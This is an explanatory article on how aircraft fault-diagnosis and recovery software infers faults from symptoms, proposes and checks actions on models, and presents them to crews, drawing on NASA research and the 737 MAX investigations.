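# Automated fault diagnosis and recovery advice in aircraft: how systems propose and check actions before a crew accepts them

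## From a fault alert to a crew decision

Automated fault diagnosis and recovery software works out what has gone wrong on an aircraft in flight and suggests what to do about it. Engineers also use names such as fault management, health management, and fault detection, isolation and recovery. A full system infers the fault from sensor readings, proposes a recovery action (reconfiguring a system, running a procedure, changing the route or landing), tests that action on a model of the damaged aircraft, and presents it to a pilot or ground operator, who accepts or rejects it. Airliners in service automate the first part of this sequence and leave much of the rest to checklists and the crew.

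A crew can approve a correct proposal without any grounds for thinking it is correct, and the same habit will lead them to approve a wrong one.

### Fault, failure and symptom

Suppose a twin-engine airliner is cruising when the oil pressure reading on its left engine drops below the limit. The low reading is a symptom, meaning what the sensors show. The fault causing it could be a cracked oil line, a worn pump, or a bad pressure sensor on a healthy engine. If oil is leaking, the engine may eventually stop producing thrust, and that loss of thrust is the failure.

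The distinction follows NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft that the agency had not yet approved. The handbook defines a failure as "the unacceptable performance of an intended function" and a fault as the physical or logical cause that explains it. Diagnosis infers faults from symptoms. When the evidence is not enough to tell the cracked line, the worn pump and the bad sensor apart, the three form an ambiguity group. A pilot might split the group through active diagnosis, which here means reducing thrust on the left engine and watching the gauge, since a stuck sensor would show no change.

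Other bodies define these words differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the international federation of control engineers (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation in some property of the system and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to work. A pump that cuts out for ten seconds and recovers has therefore not failed by IFAC's definition, though it may well have by NASA's. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guidance circular for manufacturers from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses a still broader definition that counts malfunction as well as loss of function as failure. Comparing detection rates between two papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

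### How a present airliner handles a fault

When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, the cockpit alerting system assigns the condition a level of urgency and chooses the lights, sounds and text that go with that level. The crew is not alerted to every fault. Under the FAA circular, pilots may not need to know that one of several redundant sensors has failed, but the loss of a sensor with no backup should raise an alert.

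In the US, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) ranks alerts as warnings, cautions and advisories. A warning is red and requires the crew to be aware and respond immediately. A caution is amber or yellow and requires immediate awareness, but the crew can respond later. An advisory may be any colour except red or green and may need no response. Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, typically sight and hearing.

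The two familiar alerting systems are EICAS (Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System), found chiefly on Boeing aircraft, and ECAM (electronic centralized aircraft monitoring), found on Airbus aircraft. Stephens's guide for flight-simulation hobbyists, *What is EICAS, and how is it different from Airbus ECAM?*, gives the usual simplified distinction. EICAS identifies the condition and works with the aircraft's checklist system, while ECAM generally also lists the corrective actions in order and opens the relevant system page. Details vary by aircraft type. With either system, somebody wrote the procedure in advance for a condition they had foreseen. A few alerts, such as autopilot disconnection, have no checklist because training covers the response.

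SmartCockpit's *ECAM Philosophy*, a set of training slides for the Airbus A340, describes how the two pilots divide the work. The first pilot to notice the alert cancels the master warning or caution and announces the title of the failure. One pilot flies and navigates. After a failure at takeoff, nobody acts on it until the aircraft is at least 400 feet above the ground on a safe path. The pilot flying then orders "ECAM actions", and the other pilot works through them. After the procedure, the crew reviews the aircraft's status, the landing distance, the weather, and operational and commercial considerations. They then decide what to do and inform air traffic control, the cabin and the company.

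Crews already have to consider that the displayed procedure may be the wrong one. According to *A320 Abnormal Procedures*, a set of pilots' notes, the crew checks for an Operations Engineering Bulletin before following ECAM. The bulletin identifies conditions in which pilots must disregard ECAM and follow the bulletin's procedure instead. If there is no bulletin and ECAM shows no procedure, they turn to the handbook.

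### What the arrangement leaves to the crew

One fault can set off many alerts, because every system that depends on a bad input may report a problem. Designers can merge these alerts into a single higher-level one, as the FAA circular allows, but only for combinations they have thought of. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed how hard other combinations can be for crews to handle. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes how a false reading of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) set off a stall warning along with alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the flight before the first crash, a different crew had the same false reading in the same aircraft, ran three separate checklists and landed safely. The NTSB concluded that the accident crews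 lacked tools for identifying the most effective response. It asked the FAA to set design standards for onboard diagnostic tools and then to require the tools on aircraft.

Other faults have no checklist, or have one that only partly fits. In its 2013 *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, a joint working group of US regulators, industry and researchers used cockpit observers' records and found aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. Malfunctions also figured in over half of the major incidents it reviewed and in 15% of the accidents. These percentages come from different collections of events, so they don't give the rate at which malfunctions lead to accidents, but they do suggest that crews routinely cope with malfunctions. The hard cases are the ones the designers had not anticipated, such as the British Airways 777 that lost power on both engines on final approach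 to Heathrow in 2008. People the working group interviewed worried that failures without a procedure were becoming more common as avionics grew more integrated, though the group had no count to support this impression.

The crew must also choose where to land. For the airliner with low oil pressure, the nearest runway might be short and wet, while a longer one forty minutes away might have better weather. The choice depends on how much the crew trusts the left engine, and therefore on the diagnosis. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues worked with a research tool for choosing a diversion airport. It scores and ranks the options on factors including fuel, distance, terrain and weather.

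### Eight steps, with the engine as the example

Software that took over more of this work would have to get through eight steps.

1. Detect. The left oil pressure crosses its limit and a monitor flags it. At this point the software has established only that something unexpected has happened.
2. Diagnose. The software looks at other readings. Falling oil quantity and rising temperature point to a leak; if both are steady, the pressure sensor itself comes under suspicion. An honest output may be an ambiguity group with a leading candidate.
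3. Propose. For a leak, the proposal might be to shut the engine down and divert. For a bad sensor, it might be to continue and keep watching.
4. Check against a model. Can the aircraft, on one engine, clear the terrain on the new route, reach the airport with the fuel aboard and stop on the runway? The predicted flight has to stay inside the flight envelope, the range of speeds, bank angles, vertical speeds and altitudes at which a pilot can still control the aircraft. Damage can shrink that range, so a model with the wrong fault in it can pass an unsafe action.
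5. Present. The pilot sees the proposal, along with however much of the reasoning and uncertainty the designers chose to show. That amount is the system's transparency.
6. Accept or reject. The pilot may also amend the proposal. In the diversion tool, the operator could change the weight on each factor and run the ranking again. The danger at this step is automation bias, which means following the advice, or relying on its silence, without checking the other evidence to hand.
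7. Execute. The pilot or the software carries out the shutdown and the turn.
8. Monitor. If the aircraft does not behave as the model predicted, the diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete, and the work returns to the second step.

Researchers have built parts of this sequence for decades. In *Fault Diagnosis*, Abbott laid out an early version at NASA's Langley Research Center. A monitor passes symptoms to a diagnosis program, which sends the faults it identifies to a response generator, and an interface shows the pilot the corrective actions. The diagnosis program ran on a workstation and handled single faults in engines and hydraulics. Abbott's diagram shows no separate stage for testing a response before the pilot sees it.

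In most working systems, engineers do the diagnosis long before the flight. *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2018) describes the usual practice in aerospace fault protection, in which designers decide in advance which fault each symptom indicates and link the symptom directly to a response. Cockpit checklists work in much the same way. Their writers have time to be careful, an advantage over a program reasoning in flight, but they write for conditions they can foresee. The direct mapping also fails when two faults share their first symptoms but need different responses. Schulte and Spencer built their onboard system to handle this case.

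The order of the steps can also change. Schulte and Spencer use the term "abort zone" for where continuing with a fault may no longer be safe. If a fault appears while the vehicle is in this zone, their software commands an abort immediately and diagnoses the fault afterwards.

### Four arrangements of authority

The sixth step looks different depending on how much the system may do without a person. The engine shutdown shows the range.

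| Arrangement | What the system does | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows the low oil pressure and the checklist | The engine keeps running |
| Recommends and waits for consent | Proposes a shutdown and acts only on approval | The engine keeps running |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces a shutdown in, say, thirty seconds | The engine shuts down |
| Acts alone | Shuts the engine down and reports it | The engine has already shut down |

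If a distracted crew doesn't respond, a system that requires their consent provides no help, while one that acts unless vetoed takes an action that nobody has examined.

Being able to override a system afterwards gives a crew less control than being able to approve or refuse an action beforehand. The flight control function behind the 737 MAX crashes moved the stabilizer nose-down when one sensor reported too high an angle of attack, without first giving the pilots a chance to approve or refuse the movement. Pilots could stop or reverse it with their trim switches, but the NTSB notes that if the high reading persisted, the function commanded another nose-down input five seconds later, which the pilots had to counter again.

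Time limits the choice. NASA uses "time to criticality" for the interval between a failure and the point at which its effects irrevocably compromise an objective of the system. Consent can work only if

detection + diagnosis + model check + human decision + execution < time to criticality.

A crew may have several minutes to decide on a proposed action when an engine is slowly losing oil, but only a few seconds when the aircraft is close to a stall near the ground. In the second case, waiting for approval has in effect the same result as doing nothing.

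When time allows, there is a case for having the system only advise and leaving the decision to the crew. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier and more uncertain decisions, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option. Applying this advice to a cockpit is an argument by analogy, but the report's concerns about further automation, which included loss of vigilance and decay of skills, apply readily enough to flight crews.

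### Who accepts on different kinds of aircraft

The term "autonomous aircraft" covers cases that differ greatly in how a proposed action is accepted. On a crewed aircraft with advisory automation, a pilot accepts the action, and the FAA circular treats the flight crew as ultimately responsible for operating the aircraft.

When ground staff support the crew, several people share the decision to accept the system's advice. In Brandt and colleagues' simulation, one ground operator monitored up to 30 aircraft. When an aircraft had to divert, the operator called up the ranked list of airports, agreed on one with the pilot, and sent the route over a data link. The pilot would then ask air traffic control for approval. Because the operator studied the ranking while the pilot flew the aircraft, either could assume that the other had checked it.

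An uncrewed aircraft may have a remote operator, or no one who can respond in time. Schulte and Spencer's architecture, which they flight-tested on small multi-rotor drones, can either command the vehicle directly or notify ground operators to take corrective action. Methods from such vehicles could also be used to advise human crews, but a successful drone test provides some evidence about steps one to four and none about whether a pilot would have caught a bad proposal.

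### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof about a diagnosis or control method holds for every case its assumptions cover, but a damaged aircraft may no longer meet those assumptions. In fault-injection tests, testers put a known fault into a simulation or a real vehicle. Because they know the correct diagnosis, they can count missed faults and wrong diagnoses, but only for the faults they thought to inject.

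Simulator experiments with pilots are the most direct way to find out whether people notice wrong advice, but their results depend heavily on what the simulator reproduces. When Boeing tested pilots' responses to unwanted stabilizer movement on the 737 MAX, it simulated only the movement. The NTSB found that the tests left out the stall warning and disagreement alerts that a bad sensor would also have caused, so the pilots in the simulator faced an easier problem than the accident crews did. Sample size and the choice of measure also matter. The ground-station study had six participants, and Brandt and colleagues reported their ratings and comments, which are evidence of what operators liked but only weak evidence that they chose better airports.

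In-service records cover many real flights, but they over-represent those where something went wrong. The PARC/CAST working group noted that very few sources record cases where pilots prevented a problem, so incident reports alone would not provide a fair human baseline for judging an advisory system. Accident investigations give far more detail about a single chain of events. However, agencies differ in what they emphasise, and the group found that current practice was not designed to reveal interactions between safety elements or underlying factors such as an organisation's culture.

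Certification combines analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests into an argument that a design meets the rules. A manufacturer's own evaluation can contribute to a finding of compliance, but under the FAA circular it is not enough by itself. The argument also depends on assumptions about how pilots will behave. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the stabilizer movement and respond to it promptly, but the crews responded differently on all three 737 MAX flights that the NTSB examined.

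## How software infers a fault from symptoms

Diagnosis can be as simple as looking up test results in a table that engineers filled in before the flight. Each row is a test on the sensor data and each column is a fault. A 1 where they meet means the fault would make the test fail. Engineers call this table a dependency matrix, or D-matrix. *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft* (Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes one that flew on a NASA octocopter, a drone with eight rotors.

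The software uses a table with a row for each test and a 1 under each fault that the test can detect. One test, for example, checks that the battery voltage is above 16 volts. A test passes, fails, or stays unknown if no data have arrived. In the usual scheme, a pass clears every fault with a 1 in that test's row, and a fail makes them all suspects. When a failed test has only one suspect left, that fault is the diagnosis. The computation is light enough to run in real time with hundreds of tests and thousands of faults.

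### Three altimeters that disagree

The octocopter had three sources of height: a barometric altimeter (which uses air pressure), GPS, and a laser altimeter (which measures the distance to the ground). A simplified matrix for them looks like this.

| Test | Barometric fault | GPS fault | Laser fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three heights agree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barometric height rises during a climb | 1 | 0 | 0 |
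| GPS height rises during a climb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser height rises during a climb | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In level flight, only the test in the top row has a result. If that test fails, the diagnosis is an ambiguity group of all three faults, because their entries in the row are identical and the software cannot distinguish them.

Comparing the three altimeters in pairs works well for finding a single faulty one when all three measure the same quantity with similar precision, because the faulty one disagrees with both of the others. But the octocopter's laser measures height above whatever is directly underneath, and barometric and GPS heights have larger error margins, so two healthy instruments can disagree. The octocopter's fault model treats inconsistent altitude as one symptom with three possible causes.

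The other rows require active diagnosis, in this case a climb. About 120 seconds into a test flight, at a height of roughly 4 metres, the ground station injected a failure into the simulated laser altimeter. The diagnostic software reported the ambiguity group. A second program, the Decision Maker, found a procedure in the fault model for telling the suspected faults apart, which was to climb 4 metres and record all three heights. The laser reading stayed constant during the climb, so the software identified the laser as faulty. The octocopter then diverted to a landing spot.

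This was one flight with one injected fault, a frozen reading, which is the kind of fault that a climb exposes best. If the laser had always read 3 metres too high, its reading would have risen along with the other two, so all three climb tests would have passed. The matrix would have cleared every suspect while the heights still disagreed. A 1 in the matrix also means the fault is assumed to trip the test every time, but many real faults trip it only sometimes.

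### Ranking the suspects

Probabilities can express that a fault only sometimes causes a symptom. The software starts with a prior for each fault, which is its probability before the new evidence. It multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing the evidence if that fault were present, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This calculation is Bayes' rule, and the rescaled result for each fault is its posterior.

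Here is an invented example. Exactly one altimeter is faulty, with priors of 0.5 for the laser, 0.3 for GPS and 0.2 for the barometric altimeter. During a climb, the laser reading stays flat with probability 0.95 if the laser is faulty and 0.02 otherwise. If the reading does stay flat, then

P(laser faulty | flat) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.2) = 0.475 / 0.485 ≈ 0.98.

GPS and the barometric altimeter share the remaining 2%. If the laser reading had risen, the laser's probability would have dropped to about 0.05, leaving GPS at 0.57 and the barometric altimeter at 0.38, and the software would still have needed the GPS and barometric readings to decide. The result also depends on the priors. With a laser prior of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same flat reading gives a posterior of only 0.71. For rare faults on a new aircraft, the prior may be little better than an engineer's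 guess.

The octocopter carried a monitoring program, R2U2, that can do this kind of calculation in flight and give the Decision Maker an estimate of how likely a given sensor failure is. Its inputs include the results of timed rules. One rule checks that the aircraft settles on a new heading within five seconds of a commanded change, and ignores brief glitches.

Probabilities also help in choosing what to measure next. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, built a program called the General Diagnostic Engine that picks the measurement with the lowest expected entropy afterwards. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates:

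H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability. In the altimeter example it starts at 1.49 bits. Watching only the laser during the climb would reduce it to 0.70 bits on average, compared with 0.92 bits for watching only the barometric altimeter, using the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02. So a system that could watch only one of them should watch the laser.

### Reasoning from a model of the healthy system

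A dependency matrix contains only the links between faults and tests that its makers entered by hand or derived from another model. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* proposes starting instead from a description of how the system is meant to behave. When an observation contradicts that description, diagnosis means finding the components that, if assumed to be abnormal, would remove the contradiction. This approach became known as consistency-based diagnosis.

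The method looks for conflicts. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given what the sensors show. In symbols, with SD for the system description and OBS for the observations, a set C is a conflict if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {ok(c) : c ∈ C} is inconsistent.

If a hydraulic pump is running but its gauge reads zero, the pump and gauge cannot both be healthy, because a healthy pump would produce pressure and a healthy gauge would show it. The set {pump, gauge} is therefore a conflict, meaning at least one of the two must be faulty.

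To account for every conflict, a diagnosis must include at least one member of each. Such a set is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict unaccounted for. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. *Local Diagnosis* works through a case with the same structure as the pump and gauge. The single conflict {Y, Z} has three hitting sets: {Y}, {Z} and {Y, Z}. Only {Y} and {Z} are minimal, so either Y or Z is faulty.

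If a second gauge on the same line also reads zero, there is a second conflict, {pump, gauge 2}. The minimal hitting sets are then the pump alone and both gauges together. As an illustration, say the pump fails with probability 0.001 and each gauge with probability 0.01, all independently. When only one gauge reads zero, a bad gauge is about ten times as likely as a bad pump. When both read zero, a bad pump is about ten times as likely as two bad gauges, because the probability of both gauges failing is 0.0001.

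The software derives from the model that a failed pump would make both gauges read zero, so nobody had to write that down in advance. De Kleer and Williams' program similarly combined conflicts with probabilities. Engineers supply a failure probability for each component, and the program uses the model to calculate the probability of each candidate diagnosis. It doesn't need a separate probability for every pairing of fault and symptom, which would be hard to get for rare faults.

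### Using the order of symptoms

An engine with an oil leak shows its symptoms in sequence, but the methods described so far don't account for timing. A fault-propagation graph represents the sequence with arrows from each fault to the disturbances it causes, and from those disturbances to the tests that would detect them. NASA's octocopter team built its fault model this way and generated the dependency matrix from it automatically. In a timed graph, each arrow also has a minimum and maximum delay.

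The timing of alarms can help software tell faults apart. In an example with invented delays, a cracked oil line sets off a low-quantity alarm first and a low-pressure alarm two to ten minutes later. A failed pump sets off the low-pressure alarm within seconds and never affects quantity. If the pressure alarm comes four minutes after the quantity alarm, the timing fits a leak but not a failed pump. If pressure holds steady for twenty minutes after the quantity alarm, a leak no longer fits either, and the quantity sensor may be faulty. The absence of an alarm can therefore be evidence, provided that someone has worked out when the alarm was due.

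But software that uses the timing of symptoms may have to wait for the next one, which leaves less time to respond. Sensors also report at intervals, so if two symptoms appear between readings, the software can't tell which came first.

### Faultfinder, a diagnosis program for pilots

In the 1980s, NASA Langley's Faultfinder cockpit system applied several of these ideas. It had a monitor (MONITAUR), a diagnosis program (DRAPhyS, for Diagnostic Reasoning About Physical Systems) and a response generator (RECORS). *An evaluation of a real-time fault diagnosis expert system for aircraft applications* (Schutte, Abbott and colleagues, 1987) lists reasons why diagnosis is hard in flight: faults spread while the aircraft keeps flying, information is incomplete, and the operator compensates for the problem, which can hide the symptoms.

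MONITAUR compared engine readings with the values a numerical simulation predicted, so it could flag a reading that was wrong for the current conditions before it crossed a fixed alarm limit. DRAPhyS then worked in two stages. The first stage used rules linking symptoms to familiar faults. The researchers had taken these rules from interviews with pilots and engine designers and from past cases. The second stage used a model of how the engine, fuel and hydraulic components depended on one another.

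*Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space* (Abbott, 1988) illustrates the second stage with a fan fault. The first symptom is an abnormal N1, the speed of the engine's fan. DRAPhyS tries each engine component in turn as the possible source and keeps two explanations, a fault in the fan or a fault in the N1 sensor. Shortly afterwards, N2, the speed of the high-pressure compressor, also becomes abnormal. A fan fault would spread to the compressor, but a faulty N1 sensor cannot change the compressor's speed, so DRAPhyS keeps only the fan fault.

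Some faults spread between parts that have no functional link. If a fan blade breaks off and cuts a hydraulic line in the wing, the way the engine works doesn't explain the loss of hydraulic pressure. Abbott therefore gave DRAPhyS a second model, which records which parts are close enough to damage others. The links run in one direction only, because a hydraulic line can't break a fan blade. DRAPhyS could then combine the two models to explain how physical damage led to functional effects in both the engine and the hydraulics.

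A pilot needs to know what still works and what to do next, whereas a mechanic needs to know which part to replace. Because DRAPhyS was meant for pilots, each of its explanations listed the components that the fault had definitely affected and those it might have affected. When no rule matched, the program could still identify the faulty component, but not how it had broken. Abbott's interviews suggested that this is often enough for a pilot to act on. A pilot who knew only that the compressor had failed would shut the engine down, while one who knew that the trouble was an eroded compressor blade might just reduce the throttle.

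In reconstructions of eight real engine accidents, DRAPhyS included the correct component among its candidates in seven, but it could not rank the candidates by likelihood. Abbott also reported a display study in which pilots responded faster to one composite picture of the possible faults than to several separate pictures. A composite is a sensible way to save a busy crew time, but it could also make it harder to see that the software has not narrowed the candidates to one fault.

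### Classifiers that learn from examples

A learned classifier works from recorded flights, whereas the methods above all need people to describe the aircraft or its faults. Developers label each recording with the fault present at the time, and training adjusts the program until it can predict the labels from the sensor data.

*Inductive Learning Approaches for Improving Pilot Awareness of Aircraft Faults* (Spirkovska, Iverson and Poll, 2005) describes NASA's attempt to infer damage to flight controls. The simulated airliner, similar to a Boeing 757, had an adaptive flight controller that compensated for damage so smoothly that a pilot might not notice it. The danger came when the pilot attempted a manoeuvre that the damaged aircraft could no longer perform. Because the controller had removed the symptoms that a pilot would normally feel, the researchers looked for the fault in the controller's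 own commands.

The researchers diagnosed faults in two steps. First, a program called the Inductive Monitoring System learned what healthy flight looks like from about 30 minutes of flying by two pilots. It grouped the healthy data into clusters and measured how far each new reading lay from the nearest cluster. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the pattern of those distances in roll, pitch and yaw, using labelled simulations of faults in the ailerons, elevators, stabilizer and rudder. One classifier also used clusters, and the other used decision trees, which sort data through a series of yes-or-no splits.

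Both classifiers identified at least 94% of the data from stuck surfaces, but did worse on surfaces that had lost only part of their effect. The decision trees recognised about half of such elevator faults. The researchers explain that the controller must constantly compensate for a surface stuck away from its neutral position, even in level flight, but must compensate for a weakened surface only during a manoeuvre. When the loss is small and the manoeuvre gentle, the data look almost the same as those from a healthy surface. A larger network would not necessarily help, because the signals it received might not show the difference between the two.

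The design included a display that shows the pilot a percentage confidence in each diagnosis. For the decision trees, this came from how often the relevant branch had been right on the training data, divided among the candidates when several trees reported a fault. Because the researchers chose how often each fault occurred in that data, and an airline's fleet would have very different proportions, the percentage is not a posterior like the one in the altimeter example. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which covers valve actuators on a space launcher, includes a calibration step so that such outputs can be read as confidence levels. With good calibration, about 80% of the diagnoses given at 80% confidence would be correct, at least on data like the developers' own.

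Newer classifiers can use longer stretches of raw data. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026) cut between 5% and 20% off the propeller blades of a six-rotor drone, one rotor at a time, and flew it in calm wind. Their neural network takes ten seconds of data on position, attitude, velocity, rotation rates and rotor speeds, and estimates the damage to each rotor. For every rotor, more than 99% of the estimates were within one percentage point of the true damage.

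That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The team cut each flight's recording into sliding windows, then split the windows at random between training and testing. Windows from the same few seconds could end up in both sets, so the network may have been tested on flights it had partly seen in training. A harder test would hold back whole flights, or whole levels of damage, from training. Sarker and colleagues call for trials on unseen faults, such as 30% breakage.

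Developers are applying similar networks to light aircraft. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes one that turns 30 seconds of data into probabilities for 20 classes. *LiteInception* (2026) describes a two-stage method in which the first stage checks whether the data are abnormal and, if they are, the second selects one of 19 faults. The 20-class network's probabilities always add up to 1, so if the true fault is not among the classes, the network still divides the full probability among them, and the output may look as confident as a correct one.

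### Faults outside the model

The accident that DRAPhyS failed to diagnose involved an engine that took in a massive amount of water during a heavy rainstorm and then failed. The water was the cause, but the model could only place a fault inside a component. Abbott suggested adding a component's inputs as possible sources of a fault, which would fix this gap, but it took an accident to reveal it.

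A more general approach is to allow for faults that nobody has described. In the lecture slides *Model-based diagnosis*, Williams (2003) gives each component an "unknown" mode with no rules about its behaviour. His example is a logic gate that should output 1 when both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, it cannot be in its healthy mode, which leaves the unknown mode, even though the model doesn't describe how such gates break.

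An unknown mode lets the software report a fault without forcing it into the wrong category. The drawback is that this mode is compatible with any observation, so evidence can make it less likely but never rule it out. Crews also have no checklist for an unknown fault. Abbott's fallback of naming the component is more useful here, since a crew can shut down an engine without knowing which blade cracked.

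Learned methods can also avoid the fixed list, by learning only healthy behaviour. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) trains a network on a healthy plant and keeps a separate matrix of how strongly each actuator affects each sensor. The software can re-estimate this matrix from current data without retraining the network. If one actuator's effects have changed, the fault is probably related to that actuator. The method is not specific to aircraft, and Niggemann presents it as an intermediate step between noticing an anomaly and identifying the faulty part.

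The definition of "healthy" must also fit the particular vehicle being monitored. NASA used the Inductive Monitoring System from the 2005 work in a prototype that monitored the Ares I-X rocket before its launch in October 2009. According to Tech Briefs' *Diagnostic Models for Failure Analysis and Operations*, the rocket had no failures in the monitored systems, but the prototype gave a small number of false alarms, largely because the monitoring program had learned from Space Shuttle data.

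### Failed sensors and simultaneous faults

A failed sensor is hard to diagnose because the software relies on sensors to find faults. The standard solution is to treat each sensor as a component that can itself fail, as DRAPhyS did with the N1 sensor and the pump example did with its gauges. The software then continues to suspect the sensor until other evidence confirms or contradicts its reading. In the fan example, a second symptom confirmed the reading. If the sensor had been faulty, no second symptom would have appeared, and the software would have had to decide how long to wait for one.

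Several alerts can also come from one bad reading, as in the 737 MAX accidents. A program that treated them as independent evidence could assign a high probability to the wrong fault. If the odds of a fault are 1 to 10 and an alert is ten times as likely when the fault is present, one alert raises the odds to even. Counting three such alerts from the same reading as independent raises the odds to 100 to 1. A propagation graph prevents this if it contains the path from the shared sensor to all three alerts, so the safeguard depends on the model being complete.

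The number of possible explanations grows quickly when several things break at once. DRAPhyS modelled about 40 components, which gives about 40 single faults, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. The program handled one fault at a time, although that fault could damage other parts, as with the fan blade and the hydraulic line.

Conflicts make larger problems manageable because they rule out most combinations without listing them. *DynamicHS* (2020) gives an example with five elements and four minimal conflicts: {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. No single element appears in all four, so no single fault can explain the observations. Of the ten possible pairs, only {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 5} include an element from every conflict. To find the conflicts, however, the software has to check repeatedly whether a set of assumptions contradicts the observations, and the running time depends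 largely on how many checks it makes and how hard each one is.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to identify faults that change continuously. Each actuator or sensor fault has its own set of directions in a mathematical space, and the angles between those sets indicate how well a program can tell the faults apart. Faults whose sets nearly coincide are very difficult to separate. Because no training data can cover every fault, the last layer of the neural networks continues to adapt.

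### Tests that carry their own risk

A mechanic on the ground can run an engine until they find the fault, but in flight, as Abbott noted, the need for continued safe operation limits testing. For example, reducing thrust to check an oil gauge might be harmless at cruising altitude but unwise just after takeoff.

NASA's octocopter software attaches conditions to each diagnostic procedure, such as a minimum altitude, a ground speed or a flight mode. The model allows the 4-metre climb only at certain points on the route, because climbing under a bridge, for instance, would be dangerous. The Decision Maker treats a diagnostic manoeuvre like any other action it might add to the flight plan.

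When the software suspects a faulty altimeter, it may have to confirm a minimum altitude using the same instruments it is trying to diagnose. A climb or a descent would reveal a frozen altimeter equally well, but a descent is far more dangerous. A climb is fairly safe in open air, where extra height seldom causes harm.

The entropy rule accounts for none of this. It favours the most informative measurement, even if that measurement endangers the aircraft or every possible result would lead to the same action. Engineers can add these considerations by attaching consequences to the ambiguity group. The octocopter's model does so, and Schumann and colleagues observe that the faults in a group often have similar effects. In the oil-pressure example, a cracked line and a worn pump might both call for shutting down the engine, while a bad sensor would not. The crew would then have no reason to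 perform a manoeuvre that only distinguished the line from the pump, but a manoeuvre that identified a bad sensor might keep them from shutting down a working engine.

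## How recovery actions are generated and checked against models

After the diagnostic climb showed that the laser altimeter was faulty, NASA's octocopter searched for a recovery plan, testing each step on a simple model of the damaged aircraft before adding the next. Common drone autopilots respond to a failure with a fixed action, such as returning home, holding position or landing immediately. Because that action is the same whichever part has failed, it might send a drone that cannot measure its height precisely over an obstacle.

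### The octocopter's search

The Decision Maker runs every two seconds. It starts from the current flight plan, a list of waypoints, each with a position, height and speed. The search that Schumann and colleagues describe repeats five steps.

1. Compute the capabilities left after the fault. The fault model turns each diagnosis into limits on how the aircraft may fly. A weak battery rules out steep climbs, and a stuck aileron limits how fast the aircraft can safely roll. A failed laser altimeter could mean staying at least 30 feet above the ground, because the other altimeters have larger errors.
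2. Pick the least disruptive action that these limits allow.
3. Predict the resulting state, including the aircraft's position, its remaining flight plan and its battery charge.
4. Test that state against the limits on height, speed, manoeuvres and reserved airspace.
5. If the state passes, add the action to the plan and repeat the steps from there until the plan reaches a landing. If it fails, try the next action. When no action works, backtrack, which means undoing an earlier choice and trying another.

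To glide to an emergency airport, an aircraft must have a certain height at the last waypoint before the airport, and therefore a greater height at each earlier waypoint. Starting from the last waypoint, the software calculates the height needed at the aircraft's present position. If the aircraft is already too low, the search must backtrack, rejecting the glide and trying another option.

The possible actions have a fixed order of severity.

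| Severity | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Continue with the flight plan |
| 0 to 2 | Carry out an active diagnosis |
| 1 | Reconfigure, for instance by switching to another battery or sensor |
| 1 | Skip a waypoint |
| 2 | Divert to an emergency airport |
| 3 | Land at the nearest safe waypoint |
| 4 | Release the parachute on the spot |

The search accepts the first plan that passes every test, which may not be the plan most likely to succeed. It will choose a diversion that barely satisfies the limits over an immediate landing that satisfies them easily. This is risky unless the limits already include a safety margin. The software can always fall back on the parachute, although Schumann and colleagues describe the result as a crash landing.

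In the test flight, the software ruled out continuing because the survey needed precise heights. It ruled out reconfiguring because the octocopter had no second laser and the survey pattern allowed no shortcuts. It then considered diverting to one of the three landing sites in the onboard database. The southern site lay behind a fence, which the octocopter could not safely cross without the laser. Every route to the northwestern site passed through airspace reserved for two other drones. The approach to the third site was more complicated but broke no limits, so the software chose that site and flew the octocopter there.

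A safety pilot took off by hand, gave the software control once the octocopter was stable in the air, and took control back at the landing site to land it. The flight therefore tested whether the software could choose and fly a route, but not whether it could land with a failed altimeter, and errors in height matter most during landing. Schumann and colleagues add that the demonstration did not use most of the planner's advanced features. They class the planner as safety-critical and leave its verification to future work.

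### Ranking landing sites by risk

An airline pilot choosing where to divert may have dozens of runways within reach and needs to know which are better as well as which are possible. *Emergency Landing Planning for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and Smith, 2008) describes an early version of a NASA program that ranks routes and landing sites by estimated risk. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues) describes the version that NASA later installed in an airliner simulator.

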